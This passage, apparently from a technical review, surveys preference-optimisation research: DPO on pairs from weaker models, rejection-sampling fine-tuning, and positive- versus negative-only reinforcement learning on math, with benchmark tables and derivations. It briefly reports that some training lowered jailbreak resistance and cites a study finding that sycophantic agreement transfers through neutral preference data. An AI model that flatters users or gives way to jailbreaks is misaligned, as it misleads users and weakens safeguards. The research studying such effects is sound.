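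Text with 81 headings scores very well on the chosen measure, but no reader would want it. If the responses in each pair also happen to differ in style, DPO can exaggerate that difference too, and a developer who tracks only the intended quantity would miss it.

### A model's own answers over a weaker model's

Geng and colleagues next used the model's own outputs as the chosen responses, so these could not be better than what the model already produced. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the chosen responses to 50,000 prompts by greedy decoding, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated the rejected ones.

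| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, its own answers over the weaker model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the weaker model's answers over its own | 63.2 |

In the setting where DPO reduces to SFT, the rejected responses are fresh samples from the model, so the negative gradient averages out. Here the chosen responses come from the model instead. If they were random samples, the positive term would average out at the start of training, leaving only the push away from the weaker model's answers. The chosen responses are greedy answers rather than random samples, so the cancellation is only approximate. SFT on them still sharpens the model's predictions, which may be why it lost 1.2 points.

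The gain from DPO is only 0.4 points, though seven of the eight benchmarks improved. The comparison with the run on reversed pairs is more informative, because the two runs used the same responses and differed only in which one was labeled as chosen, yet they ended 1.1 points apart. The labels were also noisy, because the 3B model must sometimes have given the better answer.

### An 8-billion-parameter model without a strong teacher

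The larger test started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which Pan and colleagues also used. In the original Tülu 3 recipe, many models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, answered about 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o graded the answers at a cost of around $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used no judge. One small model wrote every chosen response, and an even smaller model from the same family wrote every rejected one. When a 3B model wrote the chosen responses, generating the data took about 6 percent of the original computation.

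| Preference pairs | Chosen model's own average | Tülu-3-8B-SFT after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Many models | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs matched the original ones; their average lead of 0.4 points over eleven benchmarks is too small to show that they were better. The chosen responses were weak on average, but not in math. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, twice the student's 31.2, so good solutions in the chosen responses could account for much of the student's rise to 42.6 on that test.

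The pairs from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.5B provide a stricter test. The model that wrote the chosen responses scores below the student on nine of the eleven benchmarks, yet training on these pairs improved the student on eight of those nine. On GSM8K, the student rose from 76.0 to 79.8 percent, while the model that wrote the chosen responses scores 66.2 percent.

Several checks suggest that the result does not hinge on one detail of the recipe:

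- GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label in 80.5 percent of the best pairs, and training on its labels gave 62.9.
- OLMo-2-7B-SFT, a different starting model, rose from 50.0 to 55.0, against 54.8 with its own strongly supervised preference data.
- SimPO, a contrastive loss without a reference model, gave 62.4 on the best pairs.

In the best dataset, the rejected responses were slightly longer on average than the chosen ones (776 tokens versus 709), so a simple preference for longer responses doesn't explain the gain.

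Training on the 3B-over-1.5B pairs made the model less safe. Its average resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, fell from 90.1 to 74.7, compared with 79.1 after training on the original pairs. Geng and colleagues suggest that this happened because the chosen responses came from Qwen 2.5 3B, which is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model that produced the rejected ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because resistance also fell, to 82.0, with the Llama pairs, whose chosen responses came from the more resistant model. The researchers attribute the general decline to the Tülu 3 prompts, which both kinds of data share.

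### How large the gap has to be

The Qwen 2.5 family has seven sizes from 0.5B to 72B, which give 21 pairings of a larger model over a smaller one. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each pairing and had GPT-4o grade 10,000 responses from each Qwen model on a scale of 1 to 5. Benchmark performance rose with the average gap in grade between chosen and rejected responses, up to a gap of about 0.55, and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data lie on the same curve. Pairings in which the 1.5B model supplied the chosen responses produced smaller gains than their gap would predict, probably because that model is so much weaker than the one being trained.

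Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, left the student worse than before training, so a positive gap between chosen and rejected responses is not sufficient for improvement. Both runs showed likelihood displacement, in which the chosen responses lose probability, and the rejected responses lost probability too. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when even the rejected responses are far better than the student's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

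SFT on each Qwen model's answers helped only when that model was stronger than the student, and it helped more the stronger the model was. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model improved the student more than SFT on answers from the 72B model.

Two features of this comparison favour DPO. For each chosen model, the DPO result is the best from up to six datasets, selected by benchmark performance, while SFT had only one attempt. The student had also already gone through SFT on human and GPT-4o answers, so it may have had less to gain from further imitation, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. The contrast between the two methods on weak data is more reliable, because SFT on that data made the model worse.

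### The geometry of two weak teachers

The work proves a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where a model is a single vector. Inputs x are random Gaussian vectors, and the correct label depends on whether ⟨θ\*, x⟩ is positive, where θ\* is the ideal vector. A model's error rate is its angle to θ\* divided by 180 degrees, so a model 36 degrees away is right 80 percent of the time. Two teachers, θ_c and θ_r, label every input, and the student learns to prefer the labels of θ_c, the more accurate teacher.

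The loss is the log-probability of the rejected label minus that of the chosen label, with no sigmoid and no reference model. Where the teachers agree, the two gradients cancel. Averaged over all inputs, the update points along

v = θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖

Let α_c, α_r and α_0 be the cosines of the angles that the two teachers and the student make with θ\*. The inner product of v with θ\* is α_c − α_r, which is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate, however poor both are. But v also has a part at right angles to θ\*, which comes from the teachers' errors. Write e_0, e_c and e_r for these error parts of the student and the teachers, each scaled to length one before splitting. The student can improve, with high probability and for a suitable training length, if

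(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 · ⟨e_0, e_c − e_r⟩

In a space with many dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles to each other, so the right-hand side is usually close to zero. Geng and colleagues calculate that for a student with 80 percent accuracy and teachers with 70 and 60 percent, at least 90 percent of teacher pairs meet the condition when the space has more than 2,000 dimensions.

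We can use the same example to compare contrast with imitation, which the theorem doesn't do. The next table shows the average updates, ignoring sampling noise, for a student that starts at 80 percent.

| Teachers' errors | Imitating the 70% teacher | Preferring the 70% teacher to the 60% one |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the student's and to each other | Rises to 81.8%, then falls towards 70% | Rises to 80.2%, then falls towards 57% |
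| In the same direction as the student's | Falls towards 70% from the start | Rises to 100%, then falls towards 85% |

When the errors are unrelated, as the theorem's main result assumes, imitating the weaker teacher also helps at first, and by more than the contrast does, because two models with independent errors partly correct each other. The contrast helps more when the teachers make the same errors as the student. The worse teacher then makes more of these errors, and subtracting its direction removes them from the student.

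The language-model experiments, in which SFT hurt and DPO helped, look more like the second row, which is plausible for models that learned from similar text. The proof shows that a model can learn from two weak teachers, but it doesn't explain why imitation failed in those experiments. In both rows, training on the contrast for too long also does harm.

### Chosen quality against contrast

The quality-level experiments of Pan and colleagues seem to point the other way, since better chosen responses raised their scores far more than changes to the rejected ones did. The two studies share a starting checkpoint but little else:

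| | Pan and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main prompts | UltraFeedback | Tülu 3 preference data |
| Measure of quality | Score from a reward model | GPT-4o grade from 1 to 5 |
| Benchmarks | Five, with most weight on AlpacaEval 2 | Average of eleven |
| What varied | Rank of a response among five candidates | The model that wrote the responses |

They largely agree on how the size of the gap matters. Pan and colleagues argue that once the two responses differ enough, making the rejected one worse adds little, which is the plateau that Geng and colleagues found. We can't convert a gap in reward-model score into a gap in GPT-4o grade, but the gaps in the first study may all have been on that plateau.

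Both studies also find that very weak chosen responses limit the gain. Once the chosen responses are better than the student's own, the benefit of improving them further soon runs out in one study but seems to continue in the other. The benchmarks may explain part of this difference. A rise of 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, the largest effect of chosen quality in the first study, would add only about 1 point to an average of eleven benchmarks if the other ten stayed the same. Some of the weaker chosen responses in the first study may also have been worse than the student's own answers, in which case a gain from replacing them would fit the results of both studies.

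The real conflict between the two studies is over whether the chosen responses limit how good the trained model can become. Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a model to write much better responses than the chosen ones after DPO. In the other study, Qwen 2.5 3B scores 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2, but the student trained with its answers as the chosen responses rose from 12.2 to 36.1. Pan and colleagues reached about the same score by pairing their best chosen responses with their worst rejected ones.

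The argument that the quality of the chosen responses sets a ceiling on DPO relies on a special case, in which DPO's optimum is the distribution of those responses. In general, the optimum can lie well beyond that distribution, and a network with shared parameters can extend a pattern to responses that appear in no pair, as in the heading experiment. The quality of the chosen responses strongly influences DPO's result, but the evidence suggests that it isn't an upper limit.

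### Olmo 3 repeats the comparison

The Allen Institute for AI used the idea for its own reasoning models. Its report, *Olmo 3* (2025), compares DPO with further SFT on the same chosen responses. Both started from a 7B model that had already gone through SFT on long reasoning traces. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones.

| Model | Average of ten benchmarks |
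|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, source of the chosen responses | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, source of the rejected responses | 35.1 |
| 7B checkpoint after SFT | 70.3 |
| The same after further SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 |
| The same after DPO | 72.9 |

Further SFT lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven and lowered three, with the largest loss on IFEval, from 79.7 to 75.2. Geng and colleagues found the same pattern with weak data, but here the chosen responses came from a model that scores 13 points above the student. By their rule, SFT on a stronger model's answers should have helped.

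*Olmo 3* conjectures that the chosen responses were weak compared with the traces the model had already trained on in SFT, many of which came from the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B and had passed checks for correctness. If so, the strength of the model that wrote the responses is a poor guide to whether imitation will help. That depends on whether the responses improve on the student's earlier training data, and a short SFT run is the simplest way to find out.

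The gain from DPO carried over into the next stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. After 1,000 steps, the model with prior DPO training averaged 74.1 and the model without it averaged 71.9, each in a single run. For the Olmo 3 models that answer without a reasoning trace, the developers mixed size-based pairs with pairs from a GPT-style judging pipeline and found that the two complemented each other.

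### Later tests

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B on solutions to 16,500 problems. SFT on solutions from s1-7B, a weaker reasoning model, made Nemotron-8B worse, while SFT on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 improved it. DPO gave similar gains with either source, even though the R1 pairs matched verified correct solutions with incorrect ones and the weak pairs simply ranked s1-7B's solutions above s1-3B's.

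Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected responses and used stronger models for the chosen ones. Scores in mathematics hardly changed, but those in science and coding rose. The researchers attribute the gains to the wider quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. But the chosen responses also got better, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

One result from Lee and colleagues fits the hypothesis poorly. They used solutions from a single model to build pairs in all four combinations of right and wrong final answers. Training on each combination raised the student's mathematics score, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. They infer that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. But solutions with wrong answers presumably also contain worse reasoning on average,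 so part of the gain may come from DPO training itself, regardless of which response is labelled as preferred. A run with random labels would help to settle this.

Size-based labels can also be unreliable. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compared them with known answers. When exactly one response in a pair was correct, the larger model had written it in only about 66 percent of reasoning pairs, compared with 84 to 89 percent of pairs from search tasks. In one case, training Qwen3-8B to prefer a 7B search model's responses over those of its 3B counterpart lowered its score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points.

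Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues made the most serious challenge in October 2026, in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took a preference dataset with responses from many models and labels from a judge, and regenerated the responses with just one larger and one smaller model. OLMo2-1B-SFT gained 4.80 points on average when trained on the original data and lost 0.14 when trained on the regenerated versions. Six other models with up to 8 billion parameters also did worse with the regenerated data than with the original.

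They blame habits of the two models that have nothing to do with quality. Suppose a habit, such as the use of bullet points, appears in a share p_c of the larger model's responses and p_r of the smaller one's. A classifier that sees only this habit identifies the chosen response with accuracy

1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2

If the shares are 70 and 30 percent, guessing from the habit alone is right 70 percent of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't weaken this cue, whereas in a pool of many models the habit may appear in either the chosen or the rejected responses. In the Qwen3 pairs, the chosen response was longer in over 81 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent in the original data. Pairs from the OLMo 2 family had almost no length bias, but they also performed poorly. For one of these pairs, a classifier given only the formatting could still separate chosen from rejected answers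 to mathematics problems fairly well.

During training, the models also learned to rank single-pair data much more accurately than the original data, without a matching improvement on benchmarks. This fits the stylistic-cue explanation, but Curci and colleagues did not remove the cues and retrain, so the cause remains unproven. When they drew responses from nine models, still without a judge, the average gain grew for three of the four students tested, including Gemma2-2B, where it rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points. All four remained well below their results with the original data.

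The heading experiment shows how such a cue could come to dominate a model's responses, since DPO can turn a difference of one heading into dozens. Traits other than style are also at risk. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a tendency to agree with the user can pass to a model through pairs whose content is neutral. One of its experiments trains Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer Qwen3 32B answers over Qwen3 0.6B ones.

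It is harder to say why data from a single pair of models matched judged data for Geng and colleagues but not for Curci and colleagues. In both studies, the pairs came from two fixed models, with whatever habits those models had. The later study used other generators, mostly smaller students, and a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the response's length. One of its pairings, Gemma 2 27B over 9B, used two models far larger than the 1B student, much like the Qwen pairings that did harm in the earlier study.

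The later study also did not include a run with chosen-only SFT, so its results can inform how to build preference pairs but don't show whether imitation would have done any better on the same data. A developer with only weak responses would be safer drawing them from several models and checking the trained model's response length, formatting and refusals as well as its benchmark scores.

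## Training on correct solutions, with and without the incorrect ones

A preference label only ranks two responses, so the rejected one may still be good. In mathematics, a program can remove this uncertainty by comparing each solution's final answer with the known one. The chosen response is then correct and the rejected one incorrect. The model can generate both kinds by attempting each problem many times, so an experiment can drop the incorrect solutions without changing the source of the correct ones. Because the program checks only the final answer, a solution that reaches the right number through a wrong step still counts as correct.

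### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Chosen-only SFT on correct solutions is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). The model attempts each problem several times, a program discards the incorrect attempts, and the model trains on the rest with the SFT loss. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes this as the SFT objective with each sample weighted by 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. An early version, in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), kept correct solutions that set up the calculation in different ways, so one problem supplied several training examples.

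With unlimited samples, RFT trains the model toward its original distribution with the incorrect solutions removed. If the model solves a problem in 20 percent of its attempts, each correct solution becomes five times as likely in this target, and incorrect ones have zero probability. A model that matched the target would never get the problem wrong, even though it had never trained on a wrong solution. Incorrect solutions can therefore help only by making training more effective or by teaching something that carries over to other problems.

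### Adding contrast to imitation

Two studies from 2024 shaped this line of work, though their models are long out of date. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used Llama-2-70B-chat, which solved 12.5 percent of the competition problems in MATH. By comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model in a 2025 study described below solved 63.2 percent before any further training. For each of about 7,500 school problems in GSM8K, they sampled 30 solutions and formed as many as 10 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They did much the same for MATH and for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They trained with SFT, with DPO, and with the sum of the two losses, dividing the SFT term by the length of the solution.

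| Training, one round | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the correct solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with an added SFT term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

Plain DPO did worse than SFT on both mathematics tests, and on MATH it did not improve the model. The combined loss did best on every test. It beat SFT by 7.9 points on GSM8K but by only 0.9 on MATH, a lead that could be due to chance. Pang and colleagues list only one learning rate for GSM8K, 0.0000007. That rate is typical for DPO but low for SFT, so a higher rate for SFT might have narrowed the gap on GSM8K.

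On GSM8K, log-probabilities changed as the gradient formulas predict. SFT on the correct solutions raised the log-probability of incorrect solutions almost as much as that of correct ones. Training with the DPO loss alone lowered the log-probability of correct solutions, most clearly when it followed SFT. The combined loss raised the log-probability of correct solutions and lowered that of incorrect ones.

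Repeating the procedure with fresh samples raised GSM8K accuracy to 78.0 percent after two rounds and 81.6 percent after four. A single round with twice as many pairs reached only 74.8 percent, so the gain came more from resampling than from extra data. On ARC, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 5,000 in the third, because the model no longer gave any wrong answers to many of the questions.

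### Correct answers reached through wrong steps

*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) examines what goes wrong when a model trains on correct answers alone. Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B on new problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then sampled 100 solutions per problem from the fine-tuned DeepSeek model and kept up to four correct ones for rejection fine-tuning (RFT). This worked as well as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on twice as many problems. Even with one solution per problem, training on the model's own solutions beat training on the stronger models' solutions by more than a point, apparently because the model's own were easier to fit and needed less memorization.

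But adding more and more of the model's own solutions to the same problems stopped helping, and on GSM8K it eventually hurt. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to spurious steps, which are wrong or irrelevant but don't affect the final answer. In one problem, Betty has half the price of a $100 wallet and receives $45 in gifts. A sampled solution includes the line that she needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars, but doesn't use it and reaches the correct answer, that she is $5 short. SFT raises the probability of that line along with the rest, so on another problem the model may write a similar line and then use it.

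To test this, they inserted more such steps into the correct solutions. RFT on the altered data produced a worse model than the one that had generated the solutions.

Ordinary DPO did not solve the problem. With correct and incorrect solutions paired at random, it failed to improve on SFT even after they tuned beta. A wrong solution usually contains many good steps, and DPO pushes them all down. Their alternative, per-step DPO, finds the step where a solution went wrong:

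1. The model writes an incorrect solution.
2. From the end of each step, it completes the solution several times, which gives an estimate of the chance of still reaching the right answer.
3. The procedure cuts the solution off at the first step where this chance is lowest. The truncated text becomes the rejected response, and a complete correct solution is the chosen one.

A step's advantage is the change it causes in the chance of success. If the chance is 0.8 before a step and 0.2 after it, the advantage is −0.6. Setlur and colleagues prove that, for pairs sampled in a particular way and identical up to the step being compared, DPO has the same optimum as SFT with each step weighted by e^(advantage/β). At a beta of 0.5, a step with an advantage of −0.6 would get a weight of 0.30, while one with an advantage of 0.2 would get 1.49. The practical version only approximates this, because it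 pairs the truncated text with a separately written solution.

Per-step DPO matched SFT on eight times as many problems, but extra problems helped SFT very little. The fitted error rate falls with the number of problems D roughly as D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, so eight times the data cuts the error by only about 27 and 10 percent, respectively. The factor of eight also does not account for the large amount of computation needed to complete each solution from every step.

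Per-step training recovered more than 6 points of accuracy when it started from the model that had learned the inserted steps. Marking low-advantage steps in correct solutions as rejected helped further. Much of the benefit thus comes from locating the faulty step, which RFT does not do. A useful control would be SFT on correct solutions after using the same advantage estimates to remove their spurious steps.

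The benefit of per-step DPO also depends on the starting model. In a path-finding task on small graphs, it helped when started from a lightly trained SFT model and had no effect when started from an overtrained one. The overtrained model had memorized its solutions, so every step appeared to lead to success.

### Reinforcing successes or penalizing failures

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual method for training reasoning models since 2025, also uses correct and incorrect samples. In its simplest form, a correct solution earns +1 and an incorrect one earns −1, so researchers can train on either kind alone. Zhu, Xia and colleagues tried both in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. Positive-only training is RFT with new samples in every round, and negative-only training only lowers the probability of incorrect solutions.

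The formulas imply that the positive and negative halves should have the same effect on average. Let P be the probability that the model solves a given problem. The positive half minimizes −P, and the negative half minimizes the total probability of incorrect solutions, 1 − P. These losses differ by a constant, so their gradients are identical. Any difference between the methods has to come from details of training that the formulas leave out, such as small samples, repeated updates on the same batch and the optimizer.

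Small samples alone can make a large difference. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, A and B, each with probability 0.4, and an incorrect one, C, with probability 0.2. The model samples one solution, and training takes a step of size 1 on the logits.

| Solution sampled | Chance | Positive-only: change in A, B, C | Negative-only: change in A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | +0.6, −0.4, −0.2 | None |
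| B | 0.4 | −0.4, +0.6, −0.2 | None |
| C | 0.2 | None | +0.4, +0.4, −0.8 |
| Average | | +0.08, +0.08, −0.16 | +0.08, +0.08, −0.16 |

The averages agree, but a positive-only step on A also pushes B down, although B is correct. A is then more likely to be sampled next, and this chance advantage can grow until the model almost always writes A. A negative-only step raises A and B equally, because they start out equally likely. Zhu and colleagues give a similar explanation at the token level, and add that negative-only training stops once the model stops making mistakes.

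They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems, with eight attempts per problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts. AIME 2025 and AMC23 are American mathematics competitions.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC23, 1 attempt | AMC23, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
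| Positive-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Both halves, positive weight 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

With one attempt, all the trained models have similar scores. With 256 attempts, the positive-only model solves fewer problems than the untrained one on all three tests, and on MATH it does so from four attempts onward. The negative-only model never falls below the untrained one. The MATH results are the strongest evidence, because a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC23.

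The contrast was larger for Qwen3-4B. The model has a "thinking" mode for reasoning at length, but Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with that mode off. Negative-only training raised its MATH score with one attempt to 94.0 percent, compared with 93.9 for GRPO and 94.5 for the thinking mode. Positive-only training made the model worse. This suggests that penalizing mistakes can bring out an ability the model already has, but it is weaker evidence that the model can learn something new this way.

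The negative-only model may also have kept more of its abilities because it changed less. Its share of correct training samples rose more slowly than under the other methods, and Zhu and colleagues did not compare models at equal KL divergence from the starting model. They also report that negative-only training makes the model noticeably worse after several hundred updates. Keeping the positive half at a tenth of its usual weight avoided this.

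### How close positive-only training comes to GRPO

Xiong, Yao and colleagues had reached a more favourable view of positive-only training two months earlier, in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025). They trained two models on a collection of about 860,000 problems, with four attempts per problem, and averaged single-attempt accuracy over three tests. RAFT is their name for repeated RFT. RAFT++ adds two parts of PPO: a correction for samples that have become slightly out of date and a cap on how far one batch can move the model. Reinforce is the plain method with rewards of +1 and −1.

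| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT, positive-only | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++, positive-only | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Repeated DPO on fresh pairs | 48.8 | – |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce, uniform problems removed | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama. DPO, which also used the incorrect solutions, did worse than both methods that used only correct ones. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 rounds and then slowed, as the entropy of its predictions (how evenly a model spreads its probability) fell to a low level. Letting probabilities rise further in each update kept the entropy steadier and improved the later results on Llama.

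The last row shows results after removing problems whose four attempts were all correct or all incorrect. In separate tests on Llama, most of the improvement came from removing the problems with four failures, and removing those with four successes helped little. GRPO ignores both kinds because it compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. Xiong and colleagues conclude that this filtering accounts for most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce.

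One of their own variants fits this conclusion badly. Subtracting a problem's average reward also gives every attempt a weight of zero when all four fail, yet Reinforce with this change did not earn more reward. It is still plausible that training on problems with no correct attempts does harm. When P is close to zero, its gradient is usually tiny too, so the update is mostly noise, and pushing down one wrong solution mainly makes other wrong solutions more likely. A weak model often fails all four attempts. If it solves a problem in 10 percent of attempts, all four fail 66 percent of the time.

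Differences in how well the models could already solve the problems may explain why the two studies disagree. Zhu and colleagues trained on problems that their model could usually solve, where penalizing mistakes shifts probability to correct solutions. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) directly tested whether the results depend on the model's initial ability. Positive-only and negative-only training both worked well in domains where the models were already strong, but positive-only training did better where they were weak, such as on some logic tasks.

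Results from small models suggest the opposite. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. With RAFT or a positive-only form of GRPO, the smallest model collapsed within 20 steps, and the others stagnated while their answers grew shorter. On an arithmetic game, the positive-only models gave answers without any reasoning. Both methods performed worse than ordinary GRPO.

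Few replications so far have used models outside the Qwen family. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) repeated the split on three Qwen-based models, and most of the 2026 studies below also use Qwen models.

### The variety of answers

Zhu and colleagues also found that entropy stayed near its starting level in negative-only training and dropped quickly in positive-only training, with PPO and GRPO in between. Endpoint probing of GRPO is consistent with this, since the negative part pushed against the answers the model finally settled on. A bonus for high entropy is a cruder way to keep entropy from falling, because it lowers the probability of tokens just for being likely and raises that of implausible tokens just for being rare. A penalty on a wrong token instead favours the likelier alternatives.

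Including incorrect samples slows the loss of variety but does not prevent it. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning scored 8.4 to 9.5 points higher than its base model for up to 64 attempts, but had no lead at 256. A hybrid that used the trained model's choices only sparingly kept most of the single-attempt gain and did better than the trained model at 256 attempts, so accuracy can improve without the full loss of variety. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) counted different approaches to a problem instead of different wordings, and found that every model trained with verifiable rewards covered fewer approaches than its base model. Methods designed to preserve variety did no better than plain GRPO.

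Pass@k is an imperfect measure of variety in a model's solutions. It depends only on how often the model solves each problem, so a model that always writes the same correct solution to each problem scores 100 percent at every k. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO and with RFT on its shortest correct solutions. Three measures of variety moved in opposite directions under the two methods, with no overlap between random seeds, yet neither method had a consistently higher pass@k at 8 or 32 attempts. The results of Zhu and colleagues at 256 attempts are therefore stronger evidence that the model can still solve more problems than that it finds different ways to solve them.

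### Preference pairs without a checkable answer

The behaviour of the log-probabilities carries over best, since Tajwar and colleagues saw much the same in their chat experiments. The lesson about faulty steps probably carries over too, since a rejected essay may have one bad paragraph among several good ones. But that paragraph is harder to find than a faulty step, because no program can score the different ways of finishing an essay.

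Negative-only training is less likely to carry over to preference data. It needs responses that are bad in themselves, but a rejected response may be excellent and still worse than its partner. Zhu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning with a reward model has a similar problem, because whether a response counts as positive or negative depends on the others in its batch. *EAPO* (2026) tested positive-only and negative-only training on open-ended questions with Qwen3-8B. A judge model gave the positive-only answers 0.783 and the negative-only answers 0.544, a much larger gap than in mathematics. The negative-only answers were more varied and scored better on two automatic measures of overlap and relevance, and GRPO gave the best balance.

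The finding about problems on which every attempt failed applies even less to preference pairs. Four failures on one problem provide no contrast, but a preference pair always provides one, even if both responses are poor. Geng and colleagues improved models by training them on such pairs.

The effect on variety may even reverse when models are trained on preferences. In mathematics, the positive-only method lost the most variety, but *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that reinforcement learning from preferences consistently makes a model's output less varied than SFT does. A likely reason for the difference is that ordinary SFT imitates a fixed set of answers, often by many writers, while positive-only training repeatedly samples answers from the model and reinforces the correct ones. Chosen-only SFT on a fixed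 preference dataset lacks this feedback loop, so the losses that Zhu and colleagues measured are a poor guide to its effect on variety.

Variety is also less useful when nobody can check the answers. A correct solution among 256 attempts helps if a program can identify it. For an open-ended request, the user benefits mainly from the quality of the first answer, unless a judge can reliably find the best one.

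## Losses that limit the pull of rejected responses

In chosen-only SFT the rejected response has no effect, and in DPO it has the same weight as the chosen one. Several later losses fall between these two. They were designed mainly to stop chosen responses from losing probability, but their results also help show how strong the negative gradient has to be.

For one preference pair, all of these losses move the parameters along

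a · g⁺ − b · g⁻

where g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, and a and b are weights. The ratio b/a, or relative push, is 0 for chosen-only SFT and 1 for DPO. The next table applies the settings in between to the earlier example of a single update, in which the squared gradient lengths were 4 and 9 and the inner product was 5. The weight a is 1 throughout.

| Relative push | Chosen response | Rejected response | Gap between them |
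|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (chosen-only SFT) | +4 | +5 | −1 |
| 0.25 | +2.75 | +2.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −2.2 | +2.2 |
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3 |

In this example, a relative push below 0.8 makes the chosen response more likely, but the gap grows only if the push is above 0.25.

### Why the rejected response can dominate

*Rethinking DPO* argues that rejected responses dominate the DPO loss. The argument rests on how the loss changes with each response's probability:

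∂L/∂π(y⁺) = −β σ(−m) / π(y⁺)

∂L/∂π(y⁻) = β σ(−m) / π(y⁻)

Suppose the chosen response has probability 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. A small change in the rejected response's probability affects the loss four times as much as the same change in the chosen one's. If the rejected response's probability falls to 0.001, the factor is 400. The weight σ(−m) does little to offset this, because with beta at 0.1, the fall from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the margin m by only 0.46 and lowers the weight from 0.50 to 0.39.

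The derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses have the same size, βσ(−m). The factor 1/π(y⁻), which *Rethinking DPO* warns causes unbounded updates, cancels when we differentiate with respect to the parameters, because the gradient of π(y⁻) is π(y⁻) · g⁻. This leaves the ordinary DPO gradient, in which g⁻ has the bounded weight βσ(−m).

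Some asymmetry remains because a chosen response with probability 0.4 can gain at most 0.92 in log-probability, while the rejected response can fall without limit. This matters for answers of a word or two, but a long response with a log-probability of −100 has plenty of room to rise. For long responses, the sizes of the gradients probably matter more, since the rejected response's gradient is often larger.

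### Adding an SFT term

The simplest remedy adds the SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss, as Pang and colleagues did for mathematics:

L = L_DPO + α · L_SFT

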